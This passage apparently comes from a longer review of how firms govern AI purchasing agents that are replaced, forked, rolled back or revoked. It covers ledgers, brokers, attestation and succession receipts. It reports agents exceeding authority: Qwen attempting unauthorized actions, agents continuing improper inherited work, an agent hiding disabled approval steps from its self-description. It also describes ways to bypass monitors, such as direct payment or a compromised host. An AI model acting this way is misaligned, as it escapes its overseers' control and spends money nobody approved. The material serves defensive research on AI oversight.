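Combined permissions are hard to spot if a system checks the parts of an action separately. The firm approved reading prices and sending email, but it never approved emailing prices. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a permission as a description of a whole action, including the data it uses and where the result goes. Neither copy then has permission to send prices to a supplier, and combining their partial permissions does not grant it.

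Rollback already causes trouble in practice. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents restored to an earlier saved state repeated a completed action in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without a restore. They also collected reports of similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. Few researchers have worked on safe ways to roll agents back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

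### A ledger for the whole group

Zhu and Wang's remedy uses a ledger and a broker, both outside the agents' control. The ledger records each agent's current share of the grant, and the broker checks every purchase against the ledger before it goes through.

The ledger must first distinguish two installations of the same code. Zhu and Wang call each authorized installation a *generation*. They calculate its identifier from a fingerprint of its code and settings, the grant it falls under, its parent, its earlier ancestors, and a serial number that the ledger never reuses. Two exact copies therefore have different identifiers. This is compatible with Shkrob's symmetry result because the serial number comes from the ledger, not from anything inside the copies.

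When a firm replaces one agent with another, the new version begins in quarantine, where the firm can test it but the broker rejects its orders. A reviewer then approves that exact version. The reviewer has to be under different control from whoever proposed the version, so an agent gains nothing by creating more reviewers that it controls.

Next, the ledger reserves the 60 units for the new version. While the reservation lasts, the old agent cannot make new purchases. Otherwise it could spend 5 of the 60 units already reserved for its successor.

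Finally, the ledger retires the old agent and activates the new one in a single transaction that either happens completely or not at all. A server crash before the transaction therefore leaves only the old agent active, and a crash afterwards leaves only the new one active. An order that the broker accepted before the switch remains the old agent's order, even if the supplier ships it later. If the old agent's software resends exactly the same request, the broker returns the original receipt and charges nothing.

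### Dividing 60 units

Suppose the firm replaces the old agent with two, one for glassware and one for chemicals. In a single transaction, the ledger retires the old agent and activates both successors, with 35 units for glassware and 25 for chemicals. The shares may total less than 60 but not more.

Dividing the work by product separates the permissions as well as the money. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, two active agents cannot hold the same permission, so only one may order glassware. Their general model lets several agents hold the same permission if the grant provides a slot for each.

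The accounts might then develop like this:

| Event | Spent so far | Left to the active agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 40 | Old agent 60 | 100 |
| Fork | 40 | Glassware 35, chemicals 25 | 100 |
| The glassware agent spends 10 | 50 | Glassware 25, chemicals 25 | 100 |
| The firm rolls back the glassware agent | 50 | Restored glassware agent 25, chemicals 25 | 100 |
| The firm revokes the chemicals agent | 50 | Restored glassware agent 25 | 75 |

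In the rollback, the firm reinstalls the code that ran before any money was spent. The ledger treats the reinstalled program as a new successor of the current glassware agent. The program needs a new approval and can receive at most the 25 units that the glassware agent has left, whatever its old files show. The rollback does not restore the original 40 units or the later 10.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's stored state. When an operator restores an old checkpoint (a saved copy), the chosen contents come from the checkpoint, but the current permissions and revocations stay in force. The restored state is added to the agent's history as the latest entry, so the record still includes everything that happened after the checkpoint.

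Zhu and Wang's rule protects the budget but does not prevent duplicate purchases. If the restored agent has no memory of buying 10 units of glassware, it may order the same items again under a new request number. The broker will allow this as a new purchase within the remaining 25 units.

### Revocation and fresh grants

To revoke an agent, the firm adds that agent's identifier to a permanent list. Each agent's ledger entry includes the identifiers of all its ancestors, and the broker rejects any new order from an agent whose entry contains a listed identifier. The firm doesn't need to find offline copies, because the broker will reject any new orders they send.

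Revoking the chemicals agent's authority does not affect the glassware agent, but revoking the original purchasing agent's authority stops both. Retiring the original agent at the fork did not stop them, because its successors kept the authority it had passed to them.

If the firm later wants to reuse some of the revoked code, it can make a fresh grant, which starts a new line of descent with no parent. Zhu and Wang require that the person issuing the grant be independent of whoever proposed the new agent, and that no agent in the group still be active. The list of revocations stays in force, so nobody can use a fresh grant to revive an old line.

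A fresh grant must fit under a ceiling for the whole group. This ceiling limits how much the active agents can still spend, not how much the group has spent over its lifetime. With a ceiling of 100 units, the firm could grant another 100 after its agents had spent 50 of the first. That is reasonable, since the firm is deciding to commit new money.

The protocol has no step for moving money between siblings after a fork. If the glassware agent runs out while the chemicals agent has 25 units to spare, the firm has to retire both agents and make a new grant.

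### Orders already on their way

Revocation stops new orders at the broker, but the agent may have already started other work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. Suppose the purchasing agent reserves goods with a supplier and leaves a message in a queue for another program to complete the order. The firm then cancels the task, revokes the agent's login and confirms that its process has ended. The other program can still read the message and buy the goods.

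Under the method in that paper, the firm first cuts off the grant in a central ledger, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each supplier or payment service then installs a *fence*, a local rule for refusing any further order that relies on the old grant. The supplier must account for every order that gets through after the central cut but before its fence is in place. The firm also has to trace messages between services, because two services can both report having no work left while a message is still traveling between them.

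If a shared helper program compares prices for two departments and the first department's grant ends, it can continue working for the second. But it must explicitly switch to the second department's grant, so that it does not finish the first department's orders under the second's authority.

The method has three possible results: the old grant can cause no more purchases, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a supplier's system offers no reliable way to check or block pending orders, the firm can't tell, and waiting longer doesn't establish that the old grant can cause no more purchases.

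Zhu and Wang tested 17 scripted cases, and all came out as expected. A purchase-like action that the system had already scheduled still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that cut off the grant without using fences. Two runs that cut off the grant and used fences blocked the action.

### What the theorems establish

For the succession protocol, Zhu and Wang prove six theorems which, under ten assumptions, rule out the six failures for every action that the broker checks. The result about budgets depends on one inequality. For the firm's grant of 100 units, it is

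c + Σ b_g ≤ 100

c is everything that any agent has spent under the grant, including agents that have since retired, and Σ b_g is the sum of what the active agents have left. When an agent spends 10 units, c rises by 10 and that agent's remainder falls by 10, so the total does not change. A replacement or fork removes the old agent's remainder from the sum and adds the successors' shares, which together cannot exceed that remainder. Revocation can only lower the sum, and no step lowers c. So if the inequality holds at the start, it still holds after any number of generations, however the line branches.

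The theorems about handovers and rollback have similar proofs. The single transaction puts every order either before or after a handover, so the predecessor and its successor never have authority to spend at the same time. A reinstalled version has a new serial number, so it cannot use an approval that names the earlier installation.

Several of the assumptions would take effort to meet. Like Zhang and Zhang's monitor, the broker must observe every action that matters, so a copy that can pay a supplier directly would bypass it. The ledger must also never revert to an earlier state. If an engineer restored the ledger itself from an old backup, the 40 spent units would become available again even though the protocol had worked correctly.

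The rule against self-certification depends on accurate information about who controls each reviewer. It catches three accounts registered to one owner, but not a nominally independent reviewer whom the developer is secretly paying. A reviewer might also be honest but wrong. The theorems show that an approval came from outside the agent, but the firm still needs to judge whether it was sensible.

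### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and recorded the correct decision for each before looking at the results. Twenty-four of them change one of six parts of an agent, such as its code or its choice of model, in one of four ways: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in permissions, an expansion of permissions, or a weakening of the controls. The other eight cover succession, including forks, rollback and revocation. The protocol should allow 14 cases and deny 18.

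Zhu and Wang ran each of the 32 cases through two kinds of connection, one that calls the ledger directly and one that sends it messages. All 64 runs gave the expected result, with 28 approvals and 36 denials. Both connections used the same ledger, so their agreement shows that the translation worked but adds little evidence about the rules themselves.

They also compared the protocol with simplified versions of four other rules:

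| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions last as long as the login session | 14 | Allows all 18 violations |
| Any change to the software ends the grant | 18 | Blocks all 14 legitimate cases |
| Revoking a delegation also revokes what depends on it | 23 | Misses some weakened controls, forks, overlaps and rollbacks |
| Each successor must stay under a fixed ceiling | 29 | Misses a duplicated budget and two violations involving ancestry |
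| Full protocol | 32 | None |

The fixed ceiling gets 29 of the 32 cases right because most of them involve only one successor. That score is weak evidence of how it would perform at a firm that copies its agents every day, since Zhu and Wang chose the cases to cover different kinds of failure, not to reflect how often each occurs. The three errors are more informative than the score because they involve relations between agents, which checking each agent separately misses.

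To test the handover, Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 different points while it was saving the change. The system recovered to the state before the handover in 12 cases and to the state after it in 4. It never recovered with both agents active or with neither. They also tried 32 orderings of commands from two rival successors. Each time, one successor won and the ledger rejected orders from the retired predecessor. These commands ran one after another on a single system, so the tests do not cover a ledger spread over several servers.

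A separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 runs. Zhu and Wang then falsified records in 28 ways, for example by changing an agent's ancestry, and the checker rejected all 28, even though they had recalculated the checksums so that the files looked intact.

Two public agent systems provided a more realistic trial. OurArk, the project behind Zhao and Zhao's portable agents, produced a descendant by its normal method. The descendant started in a new process and ran 753 inherited tests, with no failures and 5 skipped. The broker then accepted an action from the descendant and rejected the same action from its parent.

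Zhu and Wang also tested the handover on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it worked again. They used the system's own editing tool to make one change they had written in advance, but did not run its full self-improvement process. In both trials the ledger ran alongside the public system and was not built into it, so the results show that the protocol can represent these agents, but not that either project enforces it.

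### Merging branches

The protocol gives each agent exactly one parent, so it has no rule for merging two agents. If the firm combined the glassware agent and the chemicals agent, it could safely add their remaining budgets as long as both old agents retired in the same transaction. Their permissions are harder to combine safely, because the merged agent might be able both to read negotiated prices and to email suppliers, the combination the firm was trying to avoid.

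*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for merging branches of a single task. In its example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and asks to merge that branch into its current work.

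The restored files don't show the approval or the payment, so an agent relying on them might ask for a second approval or pay both suppliers. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep authorizations in a record that the agent cannot edit. If the restored branch reaches the approval step again, the system treats it as the same action and reuses the existing approval. It also blocks any merge that would combine payments to both suppliers.

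Checking each branch separately is not enough here either. Zheng and colleagues describe a software release with two permitted plans: the normal plan gets approval before deploying the software, and the emergency plan deploys first and then files a report. Suppose a merge must keep both plans available. If the system lets the agent deploy first, the normal plan can no longer finish in the permitted order. If it blocks early deployment, the emergency plan becomes impossible. Their checker therefore rejects the merge, although each plan is safe alone.

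The method finds every safe way to continue after such a change, or proves that there is none. Zheng and colleagues verified its central parts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But it applies only to branches that share one policy and one record of authorizations, and it also relies on every action passing through the system. Two agents with grants from different departments would need another rule for whose limits apply after they merge.

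### Moving an agent to another model or server

A firm may also want to move its agent without creating a second one. Zhao and Zhao's design for agents that can change models and servers separates the agent's memory from its authority to continue. If someone copies the memory to a second server, the agents on both servers can answer questions about past orders equally well, but only the one the firm has authorized may carry on the work.

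A move has six phases:

1. The old installation stops taking work, and the system raises its authority counter.
2. The system saves the agent's identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks.
3. It checks that the saved copy is intact and that the new server has the capabilities the tasks need.
4. It connects the agent to its new model, accounts and credentials.
5. It loads the saved memory and starts new sessions.
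6. It checks the result, takes up the new authority number and resumes the unfinished tasks.

If the move fails partway, an operator must confirm that the new installation is not active before the old one can start again. Zhao and Zhao also hold that an agent should not gain permissions merely because its new server offers more tools. For example, a purchasing agent that moves to a server with access to bank transfers would need separate approval to use them.

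In one test, Zhao and Zhao killed the first worker program on the new server while it was waiting for a reply from the model. A second worker resumed the task from the saved copy and completed it once. When they submitted a reply addressed to the first worker, the system rejected it. They did not test a crash in the middle of a payment, which would be harder to recover from because the old worker might already have sent the money.

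He and Yu use a similar order for handing over the right to update an agent's state. They remove the old writer before activating the new one, deliberately leaving a gap in which nobody has authority. Zhu and Wang's single transaction has no gap, but it requires one ledger that governs both agents. If the two installations don't share such a ledger, a gap is safer because a crash leaves the firm temporarily without a purchasing agent rather than with two.

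He and Yu checked a small model of their system by computer. The check explored about 2.8 million states reachable within seven steps and found no violation of their rules. The model leaves out failures of the storage system that a real installation would run on.

### Old instructions and new memories

All these designs can restore old code without restoring old authority. Restoring old behavior is a separate problem, especially if the agent keeps memories it formed after the change.

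Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent based on the language model GPT-4.1 mini. Before each task, the agent reads a file of instructions called its self-description. Tallam replaced the original, which called for care and openness about uncertainty, with one that called for brevity and decisiveness. The agent then handled a series of requests from users who wanted fast, confident answers, and it could save what it learned as memories. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but left the memories in place.

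Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems from 1 to 7, including a suspicious payment and an urgent software fix:

| Condition | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
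| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the agent's score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. Tallam then reversed the edit, which restored the agent's old instructions, but the agent no longer followed them closely. Its score was still 3.4 points above where it began, so 68% of the 5-point increase persisted.

The experiment was small, and it is not clear that the edit caused the lasting change. The saved requests included direct statements that the users' team disliked long analysis and wanted few caveats. Tallam did not test an agent that kept its original description throughout. Such an agent might also have become more decisive after receiving these requests, so the figure of 0.68 may partly measure how well the agent remembered what its users had asked for.

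A firm planning a rollback faces the same practical problem under either explanation. Suppose the purchasing agent has saved notes that an unvetted seller delivers quickly. The firm restores the planner it tested in March but keeps the notes. The restored agent may buy from that seller, which it never did in the March tests. Zhu and Wang's prototype would not detect the difference, because its fingerprint covers the agent's policy for using memory but not the memories.

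Tallam recommends that organizations separate permission to act from permission to change, and decide which internal changes an agent may make, how quickly, and under what review. A transition envelope can include such decisions if the monitor tracks memory closely enough. For example, the firm might let its agent record delivery times freely but require a person to approve any note about which sellers to trust.

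## How a successor's claim to authority can be checked

A firm can decide which changes to its agent it will accept, but it also needs to find out which changes took place. A supplier knows even less. Suppose a supplier receives an order for 30 units of glassware from a program that identifies itself as the successor of the firm's purchasing agent. Before shipping, the supplier may want to establish five things, and it could easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

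| Claim | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A particular program is running | A signed report of its configuration | Whether anyone allowed that program to place orders |
| It descends from the agent the firm approved | A record of each update and copy | Whether the firm permitted each step |
| The firm permitted the succession | A signature from the firm or its ledger | Whether the signer understood what the successor would do |
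| It still buys carefully | Tests | How it behaves in cases the tests left out |
| The evidence comes from outside its control | Separate keys, machines and reviewers | Whether those outsiders are honest and correct |

### Attesting the configuration

*Attestation* is signed evidence of what software and configuration a system is running. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credential to fingerprints of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that a change to any of them voids the credential and forces a new authorization. For the purchasing agent, this might work as follows:

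1. When the firm makes the grant, it takes a fingerprint of each component of the agent.
2. A certificate authority, a service that issues signed identity documents, writes those fingerprints into the agent's credential.
3. When the agent places an order, the supplier sends it a fresh random number.
4. The agent's host machine fingerprints the components again and signs a report containing the new values and the random number. The number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
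5. The supplier compares the report with the credential and rejects the order if they differ.

The supplier can also leave the comparison to a service it trusts. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, calls the machine being measured the attester. It calls the service that evaluates the machine's report the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party.

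If the agent rewrites its planner at 2:00 a.m. and orders glassware at 2:05, the comparison might look like this, with shortened fingerprints:

| Component | In the credential | At 2:05 a.m. | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4f2a | 4f2a | Yes |
| Instructions | 91c7 | 91c7 | Yes |
| Tools | b03e | b03e | Yes |
| Planning code | 7d18 | e95b | No |
| Memory | 2a60 | c417 | No |

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a simpler version that covers the first three rows. In a simulated network of organizations, they secretly replaced an agent's language model. The agent kept its key and certificate, so it passed every identity check, and the new model did the work. The system stopped none of the 75 attempts without attestation and all of them with it. Attestation also raised the share of blocked attempts to use an agent with altered instructions from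 27% to 100%.

The simulation ran as a single program, which compared values directly instead of sending signed reports between machines. The design also leaves out the last two rows of the table. It would accept the rewritten purchasing agent if the model, instructions and tools stayed the same.

Attestation also depends on whoever produces the report. In Nguyen and Husain's released software, the agent's host produces it, so an attacker who controls the host can report the old values. Special hardware called a *trusted execution environment* reduces this risk. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this protected area of a computer shields a program even from the machine's owner and can produce signed evidence of the code running there.

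Even in a protected environment, an agent can acquire new tools without anyone noticing, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026). Companies that run large language models for others also usually don't offer hardware attestation. Without it, a checker can rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the new outputs with the original ones, but this gives only approximate evidence of which model was used.

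Fingerprinting a large model for every order would be slow, so the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) stores earlier fingerprints and computes new ones only for components added since.

Another option is to attest only the component that enforces the limits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a wrapper program that runs a safety check on everything an agent produces. The hardware signs fingerprints of both the wrapper and the response, and the developer can keep the agent secret. A supplier could use this method to confirm that an order had passed the firm's spending check, but would not learn whether the old planner or the new one was behind the order.

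### Memory that changes with every task

The memory row would show a mismatch after almost every task, even if the agent had only reworded an old note without changing its meaning.

One solution is to leave memory out of the agent's fingerprint. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) calculates the fingerprint from a short, fixed description and stores the agent's memories separately. It proves that reorganizing the memories cannot alter the fingerprint, because the calculation never uses them. This keeps the credential stable, but the fingerprint also stays the same if the agent saves a note recommending an unvetted seller.

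A second solution is to check each change to the memory instead of the whole memory. In *MutMem* (2026), signed records show who authorized a change and what it replaced. They do not show that the new memory is true, since someone can put a valid signature on a false note.

*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further and requires evidence for some changes. Its checker accepts a change, rejects it, or reports that required evidence is missing. Suppose the purchasing agent raises its trust in a seller because of twelve good deliveries. The checker looks for twelve separate records of dealings with that seller. If the records show only three, it rejects the change. If it cannot obtain the records, it reports that the evidence is missing, and the firm can try again later.

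This approach seems the most promising for a purchasing agent, because the firm can reserve the stricter checks for the notes that matter most. Someone still has to write the rules that pick out those notes, and the rules may miss a judgment about a seller if the agent stores it in what looks like a remark about delivery.

### Identical successors with different claims

Even a complete fingerprint cannot establish that the firm permitted a succession. He and Yu prove this with two claims for exactly the same successor. One has credentials from a person the rules allow to appoint successors, and the other from a person the rules exclude. A test that examines only the successor receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot accept the first claim and reliably reject the second.

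A record of descent adds information, but it is not enough either. Some systems record every round of training in a chain, where each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can alter an earlier entry without being detected. If an operator with general permission to edit the agent's rules deletes one that the firm had declared permanent, the chain still correctly shows that the edited agent descends from the approved one, even though that edit was forbidden.

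He and Yu tested two checkers on artificial records of 240 forbidden changes. The checker that examined only descent accepted 80% of them, while their full checker accepted none. The full checker's rules also determined the correct answers, so its perfect score shows that it follows those rules, but not that it would catch misuse in a real firm.

If someone copies a successor along with its complete, genuine authorization record, anyone who later examines the two sets of files will find them equally valid. The supplier therefore needs a live check, such as a ledger that lists only one current holder of the authority.

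*Authorized Succession Integrity (ASI)* (McFadzean, 2026), from a small independent project that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, describes a working test of two successors that behaved identically and had the same internal state, bit for bit. They differed only in who had signed the certificate at the root of their claim. The software activated the successor with the trusted signer, and that successor then completed five steps. The software rejected the other successor before it could act and recorded the untrusted signer as the only reason.

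In another of the four tests, McFadzean withdrew permission halfway through a handover. The successor never gained authority, and its cooperation was not needed.

The result with identical successors follows almost directly from the software's design, since the gate checks only signatures, not behavior. The experiment is useful mainly for showing that a system can transfer authority without checking whether the new agent resembles the old one. McFadzean states that the tests do not establish that the method resists impersonation or attack, that the certificates are stored safely, or that only one system can hold authority at a time. The tests also do not show that the method would be enough to govern real systems. A thief with the trusted signer's key could presumably get any program activated.

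The project summary *Authority Without Identity* leaves open which of two forks is legitimate, how to settle rival claims, and whether every step of training is a succession that needs authorization. Zhu and Wang's ledger handles forks by giving each successor its own share. A firm could reasonably treat only the release of a new version as a succession, because the intermediate versions produced during training never place orders.

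### Succession receipts

The supplier in the glassware example probably has no access to the firm's ledger. *Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a signed document that a successor could show to outsiders such as the supplier. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sabey submitted individually to the IETF, and is not a standard. The current version dates from July 21, 2026, and expires on January 22, 2027.

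The issuer is the system that governed the handover and recorded it, which in this case would be the firm's ledger. It issues a receipt only for a completed handover. For the purchasing agent, the receipt might contain:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | The old agent's identifier, the authority it lost, and whether it was replaced |
| Successor | The new agent's identifier and the scope of its authority, such as laboratory supplies up to 60 units |
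| Legitimacy | A reference to the evaluation under which the firm approved the handover |
| Constitution | The event that established the governing rules, and the number and latest of any amendments |
| Ledger position | The last ledger entry the receipt covers and its place in the sequence |
| Obligations | Promises the successor takes over, such as an answer owed to a supplier by Friday |
| Prior approval (optional) | A link to a record of someone approving this handover in advance |
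| Evidence and signature | Copies of the relevant ledger entries, and the issuer's signature |

The supplier can check the receipt offline with the issuer's public key, a published number that lets anyone verify the issuer's signatures. The supplier must get that key through a channel it trusts. It first verifies the signature on the whole receipt, then recalculates the fingerprint of every ledger entry and verifies any signatures on the entries.

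The last required step is to compare the receipt's claims with the ledger entries. An entry must support each claim, and the claims must include every obligation or loss of authority recorded in the entries. If the entries show that the successor took over the Friday promise but the receipt's list of obligations omits it, the receipt fails.

A supplier that completes these steps learns that the issuer recorded a transfer of certain authority from one agent to another under a particular approval, but not whether the issuer was honest. Sabey acknowledges that a dishonest issuer with the right keys could invent a consistent history and sign it. This would be harder if the issuer had to regularly publish fingerprints of its ledger somewhere it did not control, because the invented entries would not match them.

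One receipt also cannot rule out other events, such as the firm revoking the successor's authority an hour after the handover, so the supplier still needs a way to check whether that authority is current. The fields in the draft identify the successor by a label, with no fingerprint of its model or instructions, so the supplier would also need attestation to connect that label to the program placing the order.

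### Behavior, and who collects the evidence

A successor can have a valid receipt and an unchanged memory and still buy badly. He and Yu point out that an agent may respond differently after moving to another model, even if all its stored records stay the same. The firm therefore has to test the successor, but its tests will cover only a sample of situations, because no program can verify every altered agent.

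*ProbeID* (2026) gives some idea of how much a sample can miss. It checks whether agents' tools have changed, by sending each tool a set of test requests and comparing its answers with those it gave when someone approved it. Changes that the requests did not reach still affected 9 of 16 agent tasks. The method also does not cover an attacker who learns the test requests and adapts to them. A purchasing agent can do far more than a single tool, so tests of it would probably leave larger gaps.

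The firm should also consider where its evidence comes from, because an agent that can switch off an approval step can also leave that change out of a description it generates of itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) warns of this and recommends recording changes where they take effect and comparing the record with independent observations. For example, if someone turns off the approval step for large orders, the payment service should record it. Zhu and Wang exclude self-certification for much the same reason.

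### Whether agents keep track of authority themselves

These checks would matter less if the successor could work out for itself what it may still do. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this when permissions depend on other permissions.

Suppose the firm authorizes a managing agent, which in turn authorizes the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent may then place orders, whether or not the firm has also authorized it directly. If the firm later revokes the managing agent's authority, the purchasing agent must stop unless it has that direct authorization.

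An accurate record therefore has to include permissions that currently make no difference. Choi and colleagues prove that, among N agents, there can be N(N − 1)/2 permissions that could each be present or absent without changing who has access today. For two agents there is one, the direct permission in the example. For ten agents there are 45, so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, histories look the same now but can require different decisions later. Recording which of the 45 permissions exist takes only 45 bits, so the difficulty is knowing that they need to be recorded.

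The tests used pairs of histories like the two above, with the same current permissions, revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model succeeded on a pair only if it answered correctly for both histories.

| Information available | Models | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extract of up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) | Four open-weight models | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| The same extract plus a trusted, up-to-date decision | The same four | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
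| Extract of up to 256 tokens | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |
| Memory the model wrote as events occurred | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | 57 and 61 of 96 |
| Exact ledger from just before the revocation | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | 94 and 88 of 96 |

The two extracts in each pair were identical and left out the fact that distinguished the two cases. Even a more capable model than GPT-5.6 could not have done much better with them.

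The models that wrote their own memories often failed to keep the information they needed, even though they had room for it. They also made mistakes when their memories were adequate. On questions where some permissions had expired, Gemma's memories passed all the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those pairs correctly.

Choi and colleagues also examined what happens when a model's judgment is wrong. In one set of 128 cases, Qwen attempted 8 unauthorized actions, and all 8 took effect. In a second set, an outside program checked each action against a trusted ledger. Qwen again attempted 8 unauthorized actions, but the program blocked them all without improving the model's judgment.

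These were artificial cases with only a few models, and no agent was replaced partway through. But a successor often starts with a summary its predecessor wrote, and a summary that lists only current permissions would omit what the successor needs after a revocation. The firm should therefore have the successor check the ledger before each order instead of relying on that summary.

Unfinished work is another risk. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents often continued improper work they had inherited. Before activating a successor, the firm should review its pending tasks as well as its memory.

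### When the right person makes the wrong decision

Suppose the glassware order passes every check. The running program matches its credential, the receipt is valid, and the finance director has signed her approval of the handover. The supplier then knows who authorized the successor, but not whether she should have. She may not have read the test results, or may not have been able to judge them. Others might even be less likely to question her decision because the record is flawless.

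Her signature may also be weak evidence of what she meant to approve. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone with a particular key gave permission from proof that a person understood and intended a specific effect. They argue that more cryptography cannot supply the second. For important actions, they recommend showing a person exactly what the agent would do, with what data, under what authority, and which sources influenced the request. The person can then approve it once, narrow the permission or refuse.

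Despite the objection, the firm needs a record of descent to check whether the new planner was authorized, which is separate from whether it is any good. If the director had the power to approve successors and chose a poor one, the planner still has authority, at least until somebody withdraws it. The firm would then cancel the grant and ask her to explain her decision. But if her approval was forged, the planner's order was unauthorized even if the planner is excellent, and the firm would look for an intruder and tell the supplier not to ship.

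The record also makes the decision easier to challenge. Without the record, the director could say she had approved an earlier version, and nobody could show otherwise.

This reply assumes that the director had the power to approve successors. A record can show that the firm's board gave her that power, but someone can then ask where the board got its own. *Authority Without Identity* raises the same problem about revocation, since whoever withdraws authority seems to need authority too, which could lead to an endless regress. Another signature would only extend the regress, which on Hart's account ends with rules that people accept. For a firm, these include company law and its own procedures for spending money. If the owners dispute the director's power to approve agents, a court can examine those rules and how the firm has applied them, as it would if she had hired a human buyer.
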